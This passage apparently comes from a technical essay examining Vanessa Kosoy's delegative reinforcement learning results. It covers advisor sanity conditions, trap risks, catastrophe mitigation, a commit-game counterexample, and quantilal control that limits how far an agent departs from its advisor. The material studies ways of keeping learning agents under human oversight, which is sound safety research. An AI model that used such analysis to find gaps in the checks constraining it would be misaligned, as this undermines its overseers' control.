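The threshold column is close to δ/ε in every row. This ratio explains why Kosoy asks for δ to be *much* smaller than ε, even though a threshold needs only some gap between them. The agent waits about 1/ε delegations for an informative choice, and each delegation carries a risk δ of entering the trap. If δ is half of ε, a threshold exists, but the advisor takes the trap before the good action one time in three, and no better test by the agent could prevent this.

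The million-fold improvement depends on how easy the toy problem is. At a horizon of 10⁸ rounds, Kosoy's original settings and general inequality would allow about 8,300 delegations, for a risk from slips of about 8 in a million. A larger risk, which doesn't depend on δ, is that the agent discards the true hypothesis. The same settings put η at about 0.023, and when N is 2 the theorem allows this to happen with probability up to roughly η. It never happens in the toy problem unless the advisor slips, but in less convenient problems the theorem might guarantee only that the risk is below about 2 percent, and an advisor's error rate of one in a billion would hardly matter by comparison.

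Unlike in the original theorem, regret in the extended result does not fall to zero as the horizon grows if δ is fixed. In the toy problem it levels off near 10⁻⁷. In the general bound, the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so the term for advisor slips rises slowly. To keep the original rate, δ would have to shrink in proportion to the square root of 1 − γ, so a horizon 100 times longer would require an advisor who errs a tenth as often.

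### An advisor who errs less as the stakes rise

Kosoy's earlier theory, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, already had an advisor whose error rate depends on the horizon. It never required any probability to be zero. In the 2017 post that presents it, where only the advisor sees the rewards, the advisor is approximately rational in the following sense. Let L(a) be the long-run loss from action a, meaning the best attainable utility minus the best utility still attainable after a. Let p(a) be the advisor's probability of taking a, and let p_max be the probability of its most likely action. Then for some number β, in every situation and for every action,

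p(a) ≤ e^(−βL(a)) · p_max

The advisor must take an action less often the larger the loss it causes. A soft-maximiser, for example, meets this condition by taking each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × the action's value). It can make any mistake, including a fatal one, but makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. Kosoy's theorem requires β to grow faster than H^(2/3), where H is the horizon.

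Take Kosoy's example of a trap action, a harmless action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1. The trap action loses all utility, so L is 1 and its probability can be at most e^(−β) times p_max. The harmless action wastes one round out of H, so L is about 1/H and the limit on its probability is only e^(−β/H) times p_max. The theorem has no fixed constant for β, but the borderline value H^(2/3) gives a sense of scale:

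| Horizon | β | Limit on the trap action's probability | How much likelier the best action must be than the harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10.5 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | below 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 1 percent |

An advisor with a trap probability of one in a billion would meet the borderline condition only at horizons below about 90 rounds.

In the comments below the post, Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, questioned whether the theory could work. He pointed out that the agent relies mainly on the advisor to avoid traps. A soft-maximiser takes every action with some positive probability unless the action is infinitely bad, and traps are not infinitely bad. The agent will therefore enter a trap with some positive probability p, which gives it linear regret, meaning that its total lost reward grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This seems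 to conflict with the theorem's guarantee that the agent will get most of the attainable value.

Kosoy answered that the objection assumes one fixed policy, judged over longer and longer periods. It is correct for such a policy, because with a constant p the expected loss over H rounds is at least of order pH. The theorem instead concerns a family of policies, one for each horizon H, and the advisor also changes with H. As H grows, p falls towards zero, so pH grows more slowly than H. The agent may risk a trap as long as the probability of entering one falls towards zero in this way. An infinite penalty, which would make any risk unacceptable, cannot arise because utility always lies between 0 and 1.

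The reply is mathematically sound, and it also fits the threshold version of DRL. If δ stays at 10⁻⁹ in the toy problem, p stays at about 10⁻⁷ at every horizon. Everitt's argument then applies, and regret grows linearly but very slowly with the horizon, reaching about 10 rounds' worth of reward at a horizon of 10⁸ and about 1,000 at 10¹⁰. Regret stops being linear only if the advisor improves.

Whether advisors would improve in this way depends on why they make mistakes. Everitt summarised the assumption as saying that an advisor takes more care as a trap becomes more harmful, and accepted that this made sense. The post gives some support for it with an environment where the reward depends only on the latest action and observation. There, a soft-maximiser who weighs the next reward with a constant parameter has a β that grows in proportion to H, which is faster than the theorem requires.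 β grows while the parameter stays constant because β multiplies a share of total utility, and one round's reward is a smaller share when there are more rounds.

That is a reasonable model of errors of judgement, where people choose wrongly because two options look about equally good, but a poor model of slips. A surgeon whose hand slips once in a million operations won't slip less often when the patient is younger and has more years to lose. If some errors happen regardless of the stakes, the advisor's trap probability can't fall below a certain level, and the condition fails once the horizon is long enough, however good the advisor's judgement is.

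The condition is probably much stronger than the proof requires, though. The 2017 proof uses it to limit the expected loss from each delegation to order 1/β. The agent delegates on the order of H^(2/3) times, so the total loss vanishes when β grows faster than that. A trap probability per delegation that fell faster than H^(−2/3) would work equally well here. At a horizon of a million rounds, H^(−2/3) is one in 10,000, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁴³ under the stated condition. The proof also uses the condition to make the advisor's choices informative, but this only requires that even a disastrous action be less likely than the favourite by a factor of e, about 2.7. A version with the exponential capped at that point, plus a separate limit on traps, would apparently support the same theorem. This is again a reconstruction, and traps would still have to become rarer at longer horizons, but at a rate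 that a careful person might reach.

Kosoy also gave Cohen a rough comparison between the two risks. The advisor's probability of taking an unsafe action in a given round is at most about e^(−β), while the agent's probability of taking one at any point in the horizon H is at most about H^(2/3)/β. If β and H are both a million, the first bound is about e^(−1,000,000) and the second is about 0.01. Cohen had asked for a bound on the ratio of the two risks that would not require the programmers to know the advisor's error rates. Kosoy acknowledged that the comparison gave some relationship between the risks but not a ratio. In the toy problem, the threshold version does give a ratio, since the agent's total risk is 1/ε times the advisor's risk per delegation, but the designer still has to set θ between δ and ε.

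### What the earlier advisor has to do better

The 2017 advisor is allowed to make fatal mistakes, but it must choose well much more often. Applying the rationality condition to the advisor's most likely action gives p_max ≤ e^(−βL) · p_max, which is possible only if L is zero. So the most likely action must be optimal in every situation. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* calls this a rather strong assumption and drops it.

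The toy advisor fails this requirement for every positive β, because it rests 99 percent of the time and resting isn't optimal. To meet the borderline condition at a horizon of 1,000 rounds, it would have to take the good action about 51 percent of the time and rest about 49 percent.

The agent needs this because it cannot see the rewards, so its only evidence about which actions are good is how often the advisor takes them. Kosoy illustrates the procedure with the three-action example and all six ways of assigning the three roles to the actions. The agent delegates for a number of rounds of order H^(2/3), notes which action the advisor takes most often, and repeats that action forever. It needs that many rounds because the advisor's preference may be slight. Detecting a relative difference of d between two frequencies takes on the order of 1/d² observations, which is H^(2/3) when d is of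 order H^(−1/3). An agent that learned this way from the toy advisor would conclude that resting was best and rest forever, with a regret of 0.5.

In DRL the agent sees the rewards itself, so it needs the advisor to reveal which actions are safe but not which are best. However, the published theorem requires the advisor to have exactly zero probability of entering a trap. Kosoy acknowledged in the October 2017 post that a version of the sanity condition that also covers corrupted states was still unrealistic for humans. It assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe, which made the formalism unsuitable for modelling the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, the application Kosoy ultimately cared about. A threshold would allow the advisor to fail occasionally, with a loss of about δ/ε in the toy problem, but the advisor would still have to avoid traps almost every time.

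## Harm that no single action causes: delay and accumulation

With or without a threshold, the advisor's main duty is to avoid particular bad actions, such as taking B in the toy problem. This rule is too demanding when a disaster may strike while everyone hesitates, because it then forbids hesitation. It is also too weak to prevent lasting damage that builds up from thousands of individually harmless choices, since it forbids none of them.

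### When resting becomes a trap

Suppose the toy problem also includes a possible disaster from outside. Until someone takes the good action, A, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance in each round of rest that the reward will drop to 0 forever. Taking A permanently removes this danger.

In the original problem, resting was safe because the agent could always take A a round later. Now one round of rest lowers the best attainable long-run value from 1 to 0.9999. That makes resting a trap action by Kosoy's definition, and a sane advisor would have to take A in the first round. The toy advisor, who rests 99 percent of the time, is not sane for any ε.

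Yet this advisor does little harm. It takes A after 99 rests on average, and disaster strikes first in only about 1 percent of runs. An advisor who never faced an outside danger but took B by mistake once in 10,000 rounds would do equally badly. The expected loss per round is nearly the same, because a rest loses one ten-thousandth as much as a slip on average but happens almost every round. The threshold from the previous section covers only the slips, because it requires unsafe actions to be rare, however little harm each one does, and the toy advisor rests nearly all the time.

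Small risks compound if the danger lasts. An advisor who rested for 10,000 rounds would have a 63 percent chance of meeting the disaster. Plaut and colleagues build this compounding into the agent's goal by treating each round's payoff as the chance of getting through that round and multiplying the payoffs instead of adding them.

Kosoy's example of a lasting danger is that someone might build an unfriendly AI. The original theorem guarantees nothing unless the advisor is already responding to that threat in the best possible way.

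### An advisor who may leak value

Later in 2017, Kosoy proved a version of the theorem for this situation. It divides the environment's states into three groups. In dangerous states a catastrophe is impending, in safe states someone has averted it, and in corrupt states the advisor or the reward signal is no longer reliable. The mitigation time τ is the expected number of rounds a good policy needs to get from a dangerous state to a safe one.

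Kosoy's new condition, called local (ε, δ)-sanity, makes different demands in each group:

- In a safe state, the advisor must be fully sane and must also never leave the safe states.
- In a dangerous state, the advisor may do anything at all with probability δ. The rest of the time it must avoid corrupt states and traps, and must take the best next step towards safety with probability above ε.
- In a corrupt state, there are no demands.

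Hesitating in a dangerous state does not count as a trap, because the condition applies to the advisor's behavior in an imaginary copy of the environment that leaves out the background catastrophe. In the real environment, that catastrophe may strike with probability up to δ per round. Resting in the copy of the toy problem loses half a round's reward and does no lasting damage, so the toy advisor meets the condition with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001. B is still a trap in the copy, so the advisor may take it only as part of the δ allowance. That allowance covers fatal slips as well as delay, but only in dangerous states.

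The proof gives the agent deliberately false hypotheses, in which the catastrophe never happens and the advisor never makes a mistake. Wrongly trusting the advisor does little harm, as in the toy problem, but an agent that believes no catastrophe can happen has no reason to leave dangerous states quickly. If those states give as much reward as safe ones, it might stay in them forever.

Kosoy's solution is to halve the rewards in each hypothesis and pair it with a twin. The twin gives the same rewards in dangerous states, at most half a unit per round, but gives 1 per round in safe states. The agent can't tell a hypothesis from its twin until it reaches a safe state, so to have low regret under both, it has to leave the dangerous states promptly.

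Suppose its regret in these imaginary environments is ρ. Lingering costs about half a round's reward each time, so ρ limits the extra time in danger to the order of ρ/(1 − γ) rounds. In the real environment, each round in danger carries a risk of at most about 2δ, counting both the catastrophe and the advisor's slips. The imaginary regret and the real risk together give a regret of order

max(δ/(1 − γ), 1) · (τ(1 − γ))^(1/4) + τδ

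Kosoy considers the interesting case to be one where the catastrophe would probably strike well within one horizon, but mitigation takes only a small part of the horizon. The bound then simplifies to

δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4)

This is the product of δ/(1 − γ), the number of catastrophes to expect if the danger lasted a whole horizon, and the fourth root of τ(1 − γ), where τ(1 − γ) is the share of the horizon that mitigation takes. Because of the fourth root, the bound is small only if mitigation takes a tiny share of the horizon. For example, if ten catastrophes were expected in a horizon and the hidden constant were 1, a regret bound of 0.1 would require mitigation to take no more than one hundred-millionth of the horizon.

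As with the original theorem, actual regret can be much lower than the bound. In the toy problem at a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.1, while the agent's regret is about 0.015. Two thirds of that regret comes from the risk of disaster and the rest from reward lost by resting.

The bound also doesn't show how it depends on ε and the number of hypotheses, both of which it treats as fixed. *More precise regret bound for drl* makes this dependence explicit, but only for the setting without background catastrophes, and says that the result should be extended to cover them.

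### An advisor who can recognise the answer but not find it

In the toy problem, the agent escapes the danger no faster than its advisor would, because the advisor's first good action both reveals the answer and ends the danger. Kosoy constructed an example, similar to a combination lock, in which the agent escapes far faster than its advisor would.

Someone must enter a secret string of n binary digits and then confirm it. Each step adds a 0, adds a 1 or deletes the last digit, and causes a catastrophe with probability δ. Once the string has n digits, pressing 0 or 1 confirms it. Confirming the right string ends the danger permanently, and confirming a wrong one causes a catastrophe. The reward is 1 per round until a catastrophe and 0 afterward.

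The advisor can recognise the right string but does not know how to search for it, so while the string is incomplete, the advisor chooses among the three actions at random. If the complete string is right, the advisor confirms it with probability ε and otherwise deletes a digit. If the complete string is wrong, the advisor deletes a digit unless it slips, which happens with probability δ.

The agent has a fixed list of N candidate strings. It can enter any candidate without delegating, because under every hypothesis the advisor might add or delete any digit. It must delegate the confirmation, since under the false hypotheses the advisor never confirms a wrong string. If the advisor deletes a digit, the agent puts it back and asks again, or moves on to another candidate.

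Kosoy lets n grow, with δ of order n⁻⁵ and 1 − γ of order n⁻⁶, so about n catastrophes are due per horizon. The mitigation time is of order n, and the bound becomes

n⁻⁵ · n^(1/4) · n^(9/2) = n^(−1/4)

The best policy enters the right string directly and has a probability of catastrophe of about n⁻⁴. The agent's probability is at most of order n^(−1/4), which also falls to zero as n grows. The advisor, left alone, wanders for at least about 2ⁿ rounds before confirming the right string. Since 2ⁿ far exceeds n⁵ for large n, the advisor's probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

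Rough estimates for n = 20 show the size of the gap. Take ε = 0.01, a list of ten candidates, a δ of 1 in 3.2 million and a horizon of 64 million rounds:

| Who enters the string | Rounds in danger if no catastrophe strikes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows it | 21 | 1 in 160,000 |
| The agent, asking its advisor | a few thousand | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The advisor alone | hundreds of millions | over 99 percent |

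The theorem guarantees much less than this. With a constant of 1, its bound is 0.47 at n = 20 and falls to 0.1 only at n = 10,000.

Kosoy notes that a string can stand for a plan that the advisor may or may not approve. Under that reading, the example resembles researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for an approval-directed agent, an AI that takes the actions its overseer would rate most highly.

Much of the agent's advantage comes from its list, though. There are about a million binary strings of 20 digits, and the agent knows from the start that the answer is one of ten. With all million on the list, it would need around 100 million requests and would almost certainly meet a catastrophe first. The theorem keeps N fixed while n grows, so the example shows that an agent with better guesses than its advisor can use them safely, but not where those guesses come from.

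An advisor for this kind of agent must also avoid confirming wrong strings, which matters more than recognising the right one. It can miss the right string 99 times in 100, but it can confirm a wrong one no more than once in 3.2 million times. If it confirmed wrong strings once in a thousand times, an agent with ten candidates would be about as likely to get a fatal confirmation as a correct one.

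### Full sanity once the danger is over

The theorem still requires complete sanity in safe states, with no δ allowance. Kosoy considers this reasonably realistic. The requirement means roughly that the agent can rearrange the world in a way the advisor would endorse, without destroying much value, and leave no impending catastrophe that the agent could prevent but the advisor could not. The rearrangement might involve the agent creating successors and destroying itself. From then on the original agent's actions have no effect, so every policy is trivially optimal and any advisor is sane.

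This argument makes the requirement much easier to meet than it first appears, because the advisor does not have to run the world after a catastrophe has been averted if something else can. But the advisor then has to judge the handover, which is a single irreversible step, like confirming the string. Wrong approvals have to be about as rare as the background catastrophe, and a plan for successor agents is probably much harder to check than 20 digits.

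The definition also requires safety to be permanent. In a safe state, every action the advisor might take must lead to another safe state with certainty. A world in which new dangers keep appearing, each at some small rate, has no safe states. A weaker definition might allow occasional returns to danger, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Small losses that add up

The catastrophe theorem deals with losses that the definition of sanity treats too strictly. Kosoy published a counterexample the same year in which the definition does not count a loss at all. The counterexample has three actions, a, b and c, where c stands for "commit".

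No rewards arrive until someone takes c. If that happens in round k, rewards of 1 arrive at random from round k to round 2k, and none arrive after that. The frequency of these rewards equals the share of a's among the first k actions in one version of the environment, and the share of b's in the other. An agent that always took the right action before taking c would receive a reward in every round of that period, and one that alternated between a and b would receive a reward in about half of them.

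At a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the best policy takes the right action until about round 6,930 and then commits, which gives a utility of 0.25. The advisor knows which version is real and always commits at the right moment. Until then, it chooses between a and b by flipping a coin.

This advisor seems sane, but it loses half the reward it could have had. It takes the right action half the time, and a wrong action loses only about 0.36 of one round's reward, less than the 0.5 lost by resting for one round in the original toy problem. Because the advisor flips its coin almost 7,000 times, these losses add up to about 1,250 rounds' worth of reward.

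The agent cannot learn from this advisor in time. Before round 6,930, committing is wrong in both versions whatever anyone has done so far, so the advisor only flips coins and no reward arrives. The two versions therefore look almost identical until someone commits. Kosoy concludes that they look exactly identical, but the agent can exploit one difference. It can take action a every time until round 6,930 and then delegate. If a was the right action, the advisor commits and the agent gets the full 0.25. If the advisor flips a coin, b was right, and the agent can switch to b and commit at about round 14,100 for a utility of 0.094.

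This is the best strategy on average across the two versions, and its average regret is about 0.08. That regret is the same at every long horizon because the best time to commit grows in proportion to the horizon. The agent always gets its first useful evidence after it has lost a fixed share of the value in one version, so the counterexample still holds.

### Why a finite environment excludes this

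Kosoy's theorems avoid the problem by assuming a finite MDP. The state of an MDP must contain everything about the past that affects the future, which here includes the number of a's and b's so far. These counts grow with the horizon, so no single finite set of states can represent them for every horizon.

Suppose we force the counts into a finite set by letting only the first 100 choices matter, with the share of right ones among them fixing the reward in every later round. Each wrong choice then permanently loses 1 percent of the attainable value. That makes it a trap action at any horizon, so a sane advisor can never flip a coin, and the agent learns which version is real from the advisor's first choice. Alternatively, suppose the reward depends on the latest 100 choices. The agent can then repair any number of mistakes within 100 rounds, so the coin-flipping does no lasting harm.

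The same division holds in every finite MDP. There are finitely many state-action pairs, so every action either loses no long-run value or loses at least some fixed positive amount. The safety clause forbids the actions that lose value. Kosoy shows in the 2019 proof that the expected long-run value stays constant however many of the remaining actions the agent takes.

A large finite MDP can still behave like the counterexample over any horizon that matters in practice. If the rules force a commitment by round 6,000, a finite MDP can represent the whole game, with about 18 million states for the counts alone. The coin-flipping advisor is sane in this MDP, and the theorem applies at a horizon of 10,000 rounds. However, the theorem's regret bound grows with t, and a non-fatal mistake can lose up to about (1 − γ)t in value. In this MDP t is at least 2,476, so that limit is at least 0.2476, which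 is all the value available. If the theorem's constant were 1, the bound would be about 2.7, although regret can never exceed 1.

Finiteness alone is therefore a weak safeguard, because the theorem is informative only if the effects of ordinary mistakes wear off well within the horizon. Kosoy expects the theory to extend beyond finite MDPs, at least to finite environments that the agent only partly observes. But the counterexample shows it cannot extend to every environment with a merely sane advisor.

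### Asking the advisor for more

Kosoy suggests that a stricter condition on the advisor, one that also rules out small losses far in the future, might get around the obstacle. An advisor who met this condition would have to choose correctly between a and b from the start, and the agent could watch. Kosoy worries that the condition may be too strict.

The worry seems justified. Chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, but the amount from any one refrigerator has no noticeable effect, and chemists identified the danger only in 1974. An engineer choosing between two refrigerants in 1960 could have taken ordinary care and still had no reason to prefer the harmless one. A condition that covers such cases requires the advisor to foresee the distant effects of routine choices, which are probably the effects people know least about.

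A slight preference for the right action would be enough in the commit game. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the advisor to have one, and its guarantee covers general environments as well as MDPs. It limits an action's probability to e^(−βL) times the probability of the advisor's favourite action, where L is the long-run loss from the action. Kosoy's later version of sanity for general environments limits the probability to e^(−βL) alone. With β at 464, the borderline value for a horizon of 10,000 rounds, e^(−βL) is about 0.983 for a wrong choice between a and b. An advisor that flips a fair coin meets the later limit, because 0.5 is below 0.983, but fails the earlier one, which requires it to choose the right action at least 50.4 percent of the time.

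An agent can detect a preference that small by delegating often enough, but the advisor must have the preference in every situation, so it still has to know which action is right. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes the research method as starting with many simplifying assumptions and then relaxing them, and says that DRL assumes less about its advisor than its predecessor did. The commit game shows that this weaker assumption about the advisor works only with a stronger assumption about the environment.

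Another approach is to limit how far the agent's overall behaviour may depart from the advisor's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this by building on quantilization, which assumes that some unknown kind of harm is small on average when people make the choices. An agent can limit this harm by not making any outcome much more likely than people would. The post extends the method from single choices to whole policies and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing such a policy. Kosoy later planned to combine the method with catastrophe mitigation, to allow for an advisor whose own policy does harm at a low but steady rate.

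A limit on whole histories does control accumulated harm. Suppose the advisor's policy leads to some disaster with probability p. If the agent makes no history more than 1,000 times as likely as the advisor does, its risk of that disaster is at most 1,000p, however many small steps lead to it. But the same limit would restrict the agent in the commit game, where over 10,000 coin flips it could raise the share of a's from 50 percent to only about 51.7 percent, even if it already knew that a was right.

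## Some chance of a near-optimal action

In the commit game, the advisor chose correctly half the time, but the agent still could not learn from it soon enough. In a finite MDP, an advisor can suffice even if it is right far less often. The toy advisor takes the good action once in a hundred rounds, which is enough to satisfy the optimality clause.

### Ten steps in a row

The agent's advantage over its advisor is greatest when a task takes many correct steps. Suppose a machine gives no reward until someone starts it, then a reward of 1 each round. Starting it takes ten steps. At each step, one of the buttons A and B leads to the next step and the other wrecks the machine for good, while a third button returns to the first step. The right letter can differ from step to step, so there are 1,024 possible codes, which the agent considers equally likely. The advisor presses the right letter with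 probability 0.1, never presses the wrong one, and otherwise returns to the first step.

On its own, the advisor has a one in 10 billion chance (0.1¹⁰) of completing all ten steps in a given attempt. It would need about 11 billion rounds on average to start the machine.

The agent delegates the first step until the advisor presses a letter, which takes ten requests on average. All surviving hypotheses then agree on that letter, so the agent can press it without asking and delegate the second step. If the advisor goes back to the beginning at step five, the agent re-enters the first four letters itself and asks again. Starting the machine takes about 100 delegations and somewhat more than 500 rounds.

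For a plan of k steps, the advisor completes an attempt with probability about ε^k, while the agent needs about k/ε delegations. If ε is 1/10, adding an eleventh step to a ten-step plan would make the advisor about ten times slower, but the agent would need only about ten more delegations, plus the rounds it spends re-entering letters.

The theorem guarantees much less than this, because its bound grows steeply with the number of hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses and a constant of 1, the bound gives no information at horizons below about 10²¹ rounds. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the numbers of states and actions are possible, but leaves them for future work. The bound is tighter if the agent knows that the same letter is right at every step, which leaves two hypotheses. At a horizon of a billion rounds, it is then 0.05, while the advisor alone would have a regret of about 0.92.

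This advantage depends on what the designer treats as one action, because ε is a bound for each state. If one action were a complete sequence of ten presses, the same advisor would have an ε of 10⁻¹⁰, and the agent would need about 10 billion requests instead of 100. Asking for the next step is therefore much better than asking for a finished plan, as long as the advisor can choose a good next step from any state the agent reaches.

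The worst state also determines ε for the whole problem. An advisor who is right half the time at nine of the steps and one time in a thousand at the tenth has an ε of 0.001. The agent would actually make about 1,018 requests, nearly all of them at the tenth step.

### What a smaller ε costs

In Corollary 1, Kosoy's main regret bound, ε appears only in the sum 1/ε + m, where m is the number of actions. The regret bound grows with the fourth root of this sum, and the bound on delegations with the sum's three-quarter power. If 1/ε is much larger than m, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the regret bound by about 3.2 and the delegation bound by about 32. In the toy problem, where m is 3, the factors are 3.0 and 26.

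A longer horizon can make up for a less competent advisor. If the advisor is right a hundredth as often, making the horizon 100 times longer keeps the regret bound the same. The delegation bound also becomes 100 times higher, so the agent may spend the same share of the horizon asking for help.

At a fixed horizon, the delegation bound grows by a factor of 32. It would grow by a factor of 100 if η, the probability below which the agent discards a hypothesis, stayed fixed, because the information that each delegation is guaranteed to provide is proportional to ε. But the best setting for η rises as ε falls, by about the same factor as the regret bound. A higher η reduces the number of delegations but raises the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, so at these settings an advisor who is less often right also makes the agent somewhat less safe. A designer who worries mainly about traps could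 keep η low and accept more delegations.

Corollary 1 also has a minimum horizon, in Kosoy's inequality (21). In terms of the horizon H, it is

H ≥ N² ln N · max(1/ε, m) / (t + 1)³

For the toy problem this is about 0.8/ε, or 820 rounds when ε is 0.001. At much shorter horizons, the advisor's first informative choice would usually come too late to help much.

The following figures are for the toy problem at a horizon of a million rounds, with the theorem's constant set to 1:

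| ε | Average number of delegations | Agent's regret | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0000045 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.51 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 2.9 (no information) |
| 0 | no limit | 0.5 | none |

Between the first two rows, the agent's regret grows by a factor of about 100, while the bound, which starts far higher, only triples. In a problem this easy, almost all of the agent's regret comes from waiting, and the wait is proportional to 1/ε. The fourth root in the bound therefore doesn't mean that an advisor's competence hardly matters.

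### An advisor who only rests

In the last row of the table, the advisor always rests. Both hypotheses predict the same advice, so the agent learns nothing by delegating. However many requests it makes, it still considers A and B equally likely to be the trap, and its regret stays at one half.

Kosoy's algorithm isn't defined for this case, because step 3 requires an optimal action that the advisor sometimes takes, and there is none. The natural fallback is to take any action that passes the safety check. Only resting passes, since the advisor never takes A or B under either hypothesis. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because delegating gives the agent nothing it could not get by resting. The agent therefore faces the same limit as in the toy problem without an advisor, where average regret cannot fall below 0.5.

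But the agent never enters the trap. The part of the proof showing that V⁰, the best long-run value still attainable, stays constant uses only the safety clause, which this advisor satisfies. So V⁰ stays at 1 however long the agent rests.

The agent with the fallible advisor had about the same regret, but half of its runs ended in the trap, where the loss was permanent. An agent that has rested for a million rounds can still collect a reward of 1 per round once someone finds out which action is good and tells its designers. Regret at a fixed horizon doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, although most people would care a great deal about the difference.

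Waiting is safe, though, only if no outside disaster can strike in the meantime.

### Actions that are good enough

If the advisor never takes the optimal action, Kosoy suggests that the theorem could compare the agent with a lower standard, the best policy made up of "good enough" actions. The advisor would then need some small chance of taking a good-enough action. For the proof to work in much the same way, the advisor would presumably have to take each of these actions with probability above ε.

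Suppose the toy problem has a fourth action, C, which gives a reward of 0.8 a round and is never a trap. The advisor takes C once in a hundred rounds, rests otherwise, and never takes A or B. The best policy made up of the advisor's actions takes C every round. An agent that knows how this advisor behaves can do so from the start and earn 0.8 a round, while the advisor averages 0.503. The agent's regret per round is 0.2 against the true optimum and 0 against the new standard.

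The lower standard still lets the agent do better than its advisor step by step. In the ten-step machine, the advisor sometimes takes each action the plan needs, so the best policy that uses only the advisor's actions is also the best policy overall.

A designer might prefer the lower standard even when the advisor sometimes takes the optimal action. Suppose this advisor also takes whichever of A and B is good, but only once in a million rounds. At a horizon of a million rounds, an agent that waits for this gets a utility of about 0.75, and one that settles for C gets 0.8. At a horizon of ten million rounds, waiting is better, with a utility of about 0.95.

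The new standard also changes what counts as a trap. In the original theory, an action that permanently removes A and B but changes nothing else is a trap, because it lowers the best attainable reward from 1 to 0.8. If the advisor never takes A or B, the action loses nothing by the new standard, and an agent could take it without adding to its regret. The guarantee would then no longer protect opportunities that the advisor does not know how to use but someone else might use later.

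### Staying close to the advisor

The limit on departures from the advisor's behaviour controls accumulated harm, and it could also relax both clauses of sanity. Kosoy proposes using this limit instead of dividing actions into permitted and forbidden ones, and compares the result to the advisor on their best day.

The proposal measures the departure by Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q. For a number α called the order,

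D_α(P‖Q) = ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1)] / (α − 1)

where x is drawn from P. As α approaches 1, this becomes the average logarithm of the ratio P(x)/Q(x), known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio.

Suppose the toy advisor rests 99 percent of the time and takes A 1 percent of the time, and the agent rests 80 percent of the time and takes A 20 percent of the time. The agent takes A 20 times as often as the advisor, so the divergence of infinite order is ln 20, or about 3.0. The KL divergence is only about 0.43, because the agent usually does what the advisor would do.

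*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an agent that maximises its score minus some multiple of this divergence, so its behaviour is a compromise between imitation and pure maximisation. At infinite order the agent is a quantilizer, which ranks the actions a person might take by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, keeping the relative probabilities the person would give them. If the fraction is 5 percent, no action is more than 20 times as likely as it would be for the person.

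With such a limit, the advisor's chance of a fatal slip no longer has to be zero, and the designer doesn't need a threshold that separates slips from good actions. If the slip rate is 10⁻⁹ and the horizon is a million rounds, the advisor spends about 0.1 percent of the discounted time in the trap. An agent with a limit of 20 spends at most 2 percent there, whatever the trap is.

The limit also reduces the agent's reward. In the toy problem, a limit of 20 lets the agent take A at most 20 percent of the time, for a reward of 0.6 a round. The agent needs a limit of 100, which is 1/ε, to take A every round. The guarantee on time in the trap then weakens to about 10 percent, compared with a risk of one in ten million for the threshold version of DRL. The threshold version's risk is lower because it uses what the agent has learned about which actions are safe, while the limit on the ratio has to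 protect against any harm, including harm that always comes with A.

### What Kosoy proved about quantilization

Kosoy's 2018 post on quantilal control covers only finite MDPs that the agent knows. Besides the known reward, each state has an unknown, nonnegative penalty. The agent knows only that the penalty averages at most 1 under a reference policy, which it also knows. A quantilal policy maximizes reward minus w times the penalty in the worst case that this bound allows, where w is the weight given to the penalty.

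Kosoy proved that this is the same as maximising

expected reward − w · (largest ratio)

where the ratio compares the share of discounted time that the agent and the reference policy spend in each state. The largest ratio is the exponential of the infinite-order divergence, so here the cost rises with the ratio itself and not its logarithm.

Suppose an agent in the toy problem knows that A gives a reward of 1 a round and is not a trap, but suspects that some actions do hidden harm. The advisor takes A once in a hundred rounds. If the advisor's hidden harm averages 0.005 a round, then in the worst case A causes all of it, 0.5 each time, which exactly cancels A's advantage over resting. So the quantilal policy always takes A if w is below 0.005, and copies the advisor if w is above that.

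Kosoy also proved that a quantilal policy always exists and that, with the usual discounting, it can depend on the current state alone. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize. The post's polynomial-time algorithm approximates such a policy to any desired accuracy, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) later showed that an exact one can also be computed in polynomial time. When the environment and the reference policy are known, computing a quantilal policy is therefore not much harder than ordinary planning.

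The agent in DRL knows neither, and combining the two theories remains a proposal. Kosoy expected the combination to make the sanity condition unnecessary but to weaken the guarantee in two ways. Regret would be relative to the best value that a quantilal policy can guarantee, which may be well below the optimum. The bound would also contain a term proportional to the rate at which the advisor falls into traps.

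An agent that has to learn the advisor's policy as it goes faces a difficulty that the 2018 results avoid. At the start of the toy problem, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, so it predicts that the advisor will take A and B with probability 0.005 each. If the agent may take an action with up to 20 times its predicted probability, it can take B 10 percent of the time, although the real advisor never does. Cohen and colleagues found a similar weakness in KL penalties that use a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. Because a DRL agent can delegate, it could avoid this problem by applying the limit under every surviving hypothesis separately and asking for help whenever the hypotheses conflict, but nobody seems to have proved a regret bound for such an agent.

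### A limit on steps or on whole plans

How much the agent can gain also depends on whether the limit applies to single steps or to whole plans. In the ten-step machine, a limit of 10 at each step lets the agent press the right letter every time. Those ten factors multiply to 10 billion over the whole plan. If the limit were 100 for the whole plan, the agent could complete only one attempt in 100 million.

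*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives a similar example with Sudoku. Suppose an AI can solve the puzzles, but not the way a person would, so its imitation of a person almost never produces a correct grid. A quantilizer based on that imitation will rarely solve the puzzle either, unless the designer gives the divergence very little weight.

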